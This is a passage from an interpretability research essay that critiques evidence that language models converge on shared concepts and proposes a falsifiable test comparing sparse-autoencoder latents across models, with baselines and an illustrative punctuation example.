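The choice of models matters even more. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between Llama and each of nine candidates, and tested whether the map could identify the matching text among 4,096. It did so for at least 98% of texts with four of the candidates. They excluded the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, for which the map identified less than 5%. The overlap of 0.6 therefore describes models already known to align well.

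The five failures do not clearly show that the models learned different concepts, because a linear map can fail for other reasons, such as a few activation dimensions with extreme values. SharedSAE included a smaller Gemma 3 model without difficulty, although it used activations from a later layer of that model.

The shared SAE also lost some content. When Kim and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the shared SAE's reconstruction, next-token loss rose two to six times as much as it did with an SAE trained on that model alone. If a model has concepts that the others lack, some of those concepts may be in the part of its activations that the shared SAE fails to reconstruct, and comparing active latents would miss them.

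### When every mismatch has an excuse

Correcting for granularity creates the opposite problem, because mismatches become easy to explain away. If model A has a latent with no counterpart in model B, a supporter of the hypothesis can reply that B divides the concept more finely. If no finer latents turn up, B may have learned a different subset of the natural abstractions, B's SAE may have missed the concept, or B may fall outside the class of systems that the hypothesis covers. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that this class has unclear boundaries, and give Wentworth's working description as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures".

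Each reply is reasonable in some cases. But if researchers can always use these replies to explain away a mismatch between dictionaries, then a match isn't evidence for the hypothesis.

Matching groups of latents instead of single ones makes the problem worse unless something limits the groups. B's latents together describe most of B's activations, and those activations depend on the text. So a regression that can freely weight 32,768 latents could predict many properties of the text, including ones for which B has no distinct concept. Optimal transport has a similar weakness because it can match one latent to many others.

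For a test to be useful, researchers must therefore decide in advance how large a group of features may be, which data they will use to select it, and what result would count as failure.

### A test that could fail

The following illustrative design uses invented numbers. Model A's SAE has a punctuation latent, and the design tests whether model B has the same content at a finer granularity.

1. Choose A's latents without looking at B, and take them from content that is common in both models' training text. If the recovery principle holds, common content is what two dictionaries should share first.
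2. On one set of documents, select at most eight of B's latents and give each a positive weight, so that the weighted sum predicts A's latent as well as possible.
3. On a separate set of documents, measure how well the same weighted sum predicts A's latent.
4. Repeat the procedure with the baselines described below.

If $f$ is the activation of A's latent, $f'_k$ the activations of B's latents and $G$ the selected group, the score is

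$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f - \sum_{k\in G} w_k f'_k)^2\big]}{\text{Var}(f)}, \qquad |G|\le 8,\quad w_k \ge 0$$

A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Suppose 10% of tokens are punctuation marks, and 50% of those marks are commas, 40% are full stops and 10% are question marks. A's latent fires on all three marks, B has a separate latent for each, and every latent fires at a strength of 1. The correlation between A's latent and B's comma latent is 0.69, so a threshold of 0.7 would label A's latent an orphan. Predicting A's latent from the comma latent alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.44. Adding the full-stop latent raises it to 0.89, and adding the question-mark latent raises it to 1.

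The pattern changes if B's four latents in the earlier circle example are rotated by 45 degrees. The best positive combination of B's latents then predicts one of A's latents with an $R^2$ of 0.77, and no larger group improves it. But a linear map from all four of either model's latents recovers the point on the circle exactly. The test therefore needs another stage that predicts the combined contribution of a group of A's latents from a group of B's, again with fixed group sizes and separate data.

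If that fails too, a linear probe on B's activations can show whether the content is missing from B or only from its dictionary.

| Result on the separate documents | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One of B's latents predicts A's latent | The same division |
| A small group predicts it, but no single latent does | B divides the concept more finely |
| Only groups on both sides predict each other | A different choice of directions |
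| Only a probe on B's activations succeeds | B's SAE left the content out |
| Nothing succeeds | B lacks the content, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read |

The test also has to be run in the other direction. If A had the comma latent and B had only a general punctuation latent, B's latent would predict A's with an $R^2$ of 0.47, and adding B's other latents could not improve the prediction. Predicting B's latent from A's would show that B has the coarser division.

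Three baselines help interpret the scores. The easiest to beat consists of random groups of latents that fire about as often as the selected ones, similar to the permutations in SharedSAE. These groups should score close to zero on new documents, so beating them shows only that the match is not due to chance.

An untrained copy of B, with its own SAE, is a harder baseline. A network with random weights still gives each token its own vector, so its SAE could have latents for commas and full stops, and these might predict A's punctuation latent very well. SAEs trained on an untrained GPT-2 agreed poorly between seeds, but a group of their latents could still predict something as simple as punctuation. Punctuation therefore illustrates granularity well but is a poor test of whether two models learned the same abstraction. Latents that depend on context, such as one for sarcasm, would be more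 informative, because an untrained network should predict them badly.

The third baseline is a second SAE trained on model A. If this SAE predicts a latent with an $R^2$ of 0.8, we can't expect model B to do much better, and a score of 0.75 from B would be weak evidence of any difference between the models.

Convergence would fail this test if the second SAE on A's network predicted most of A's common, context-dependent latents, but B predicted them no better than an untrained copy of B did, and the group comparison and the probe also failed. Neither finer division nor unlucky seeds could explain that result. It would be a weak explanation that the models had learned different subsets of features, because both would have encountered the content often. Failure at the earlier stages is a real possibility. Comparing groups of latents recovered very few pairs in Li's work, even between seeds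 of one vision encoder, although his criterion was stricter than this one.
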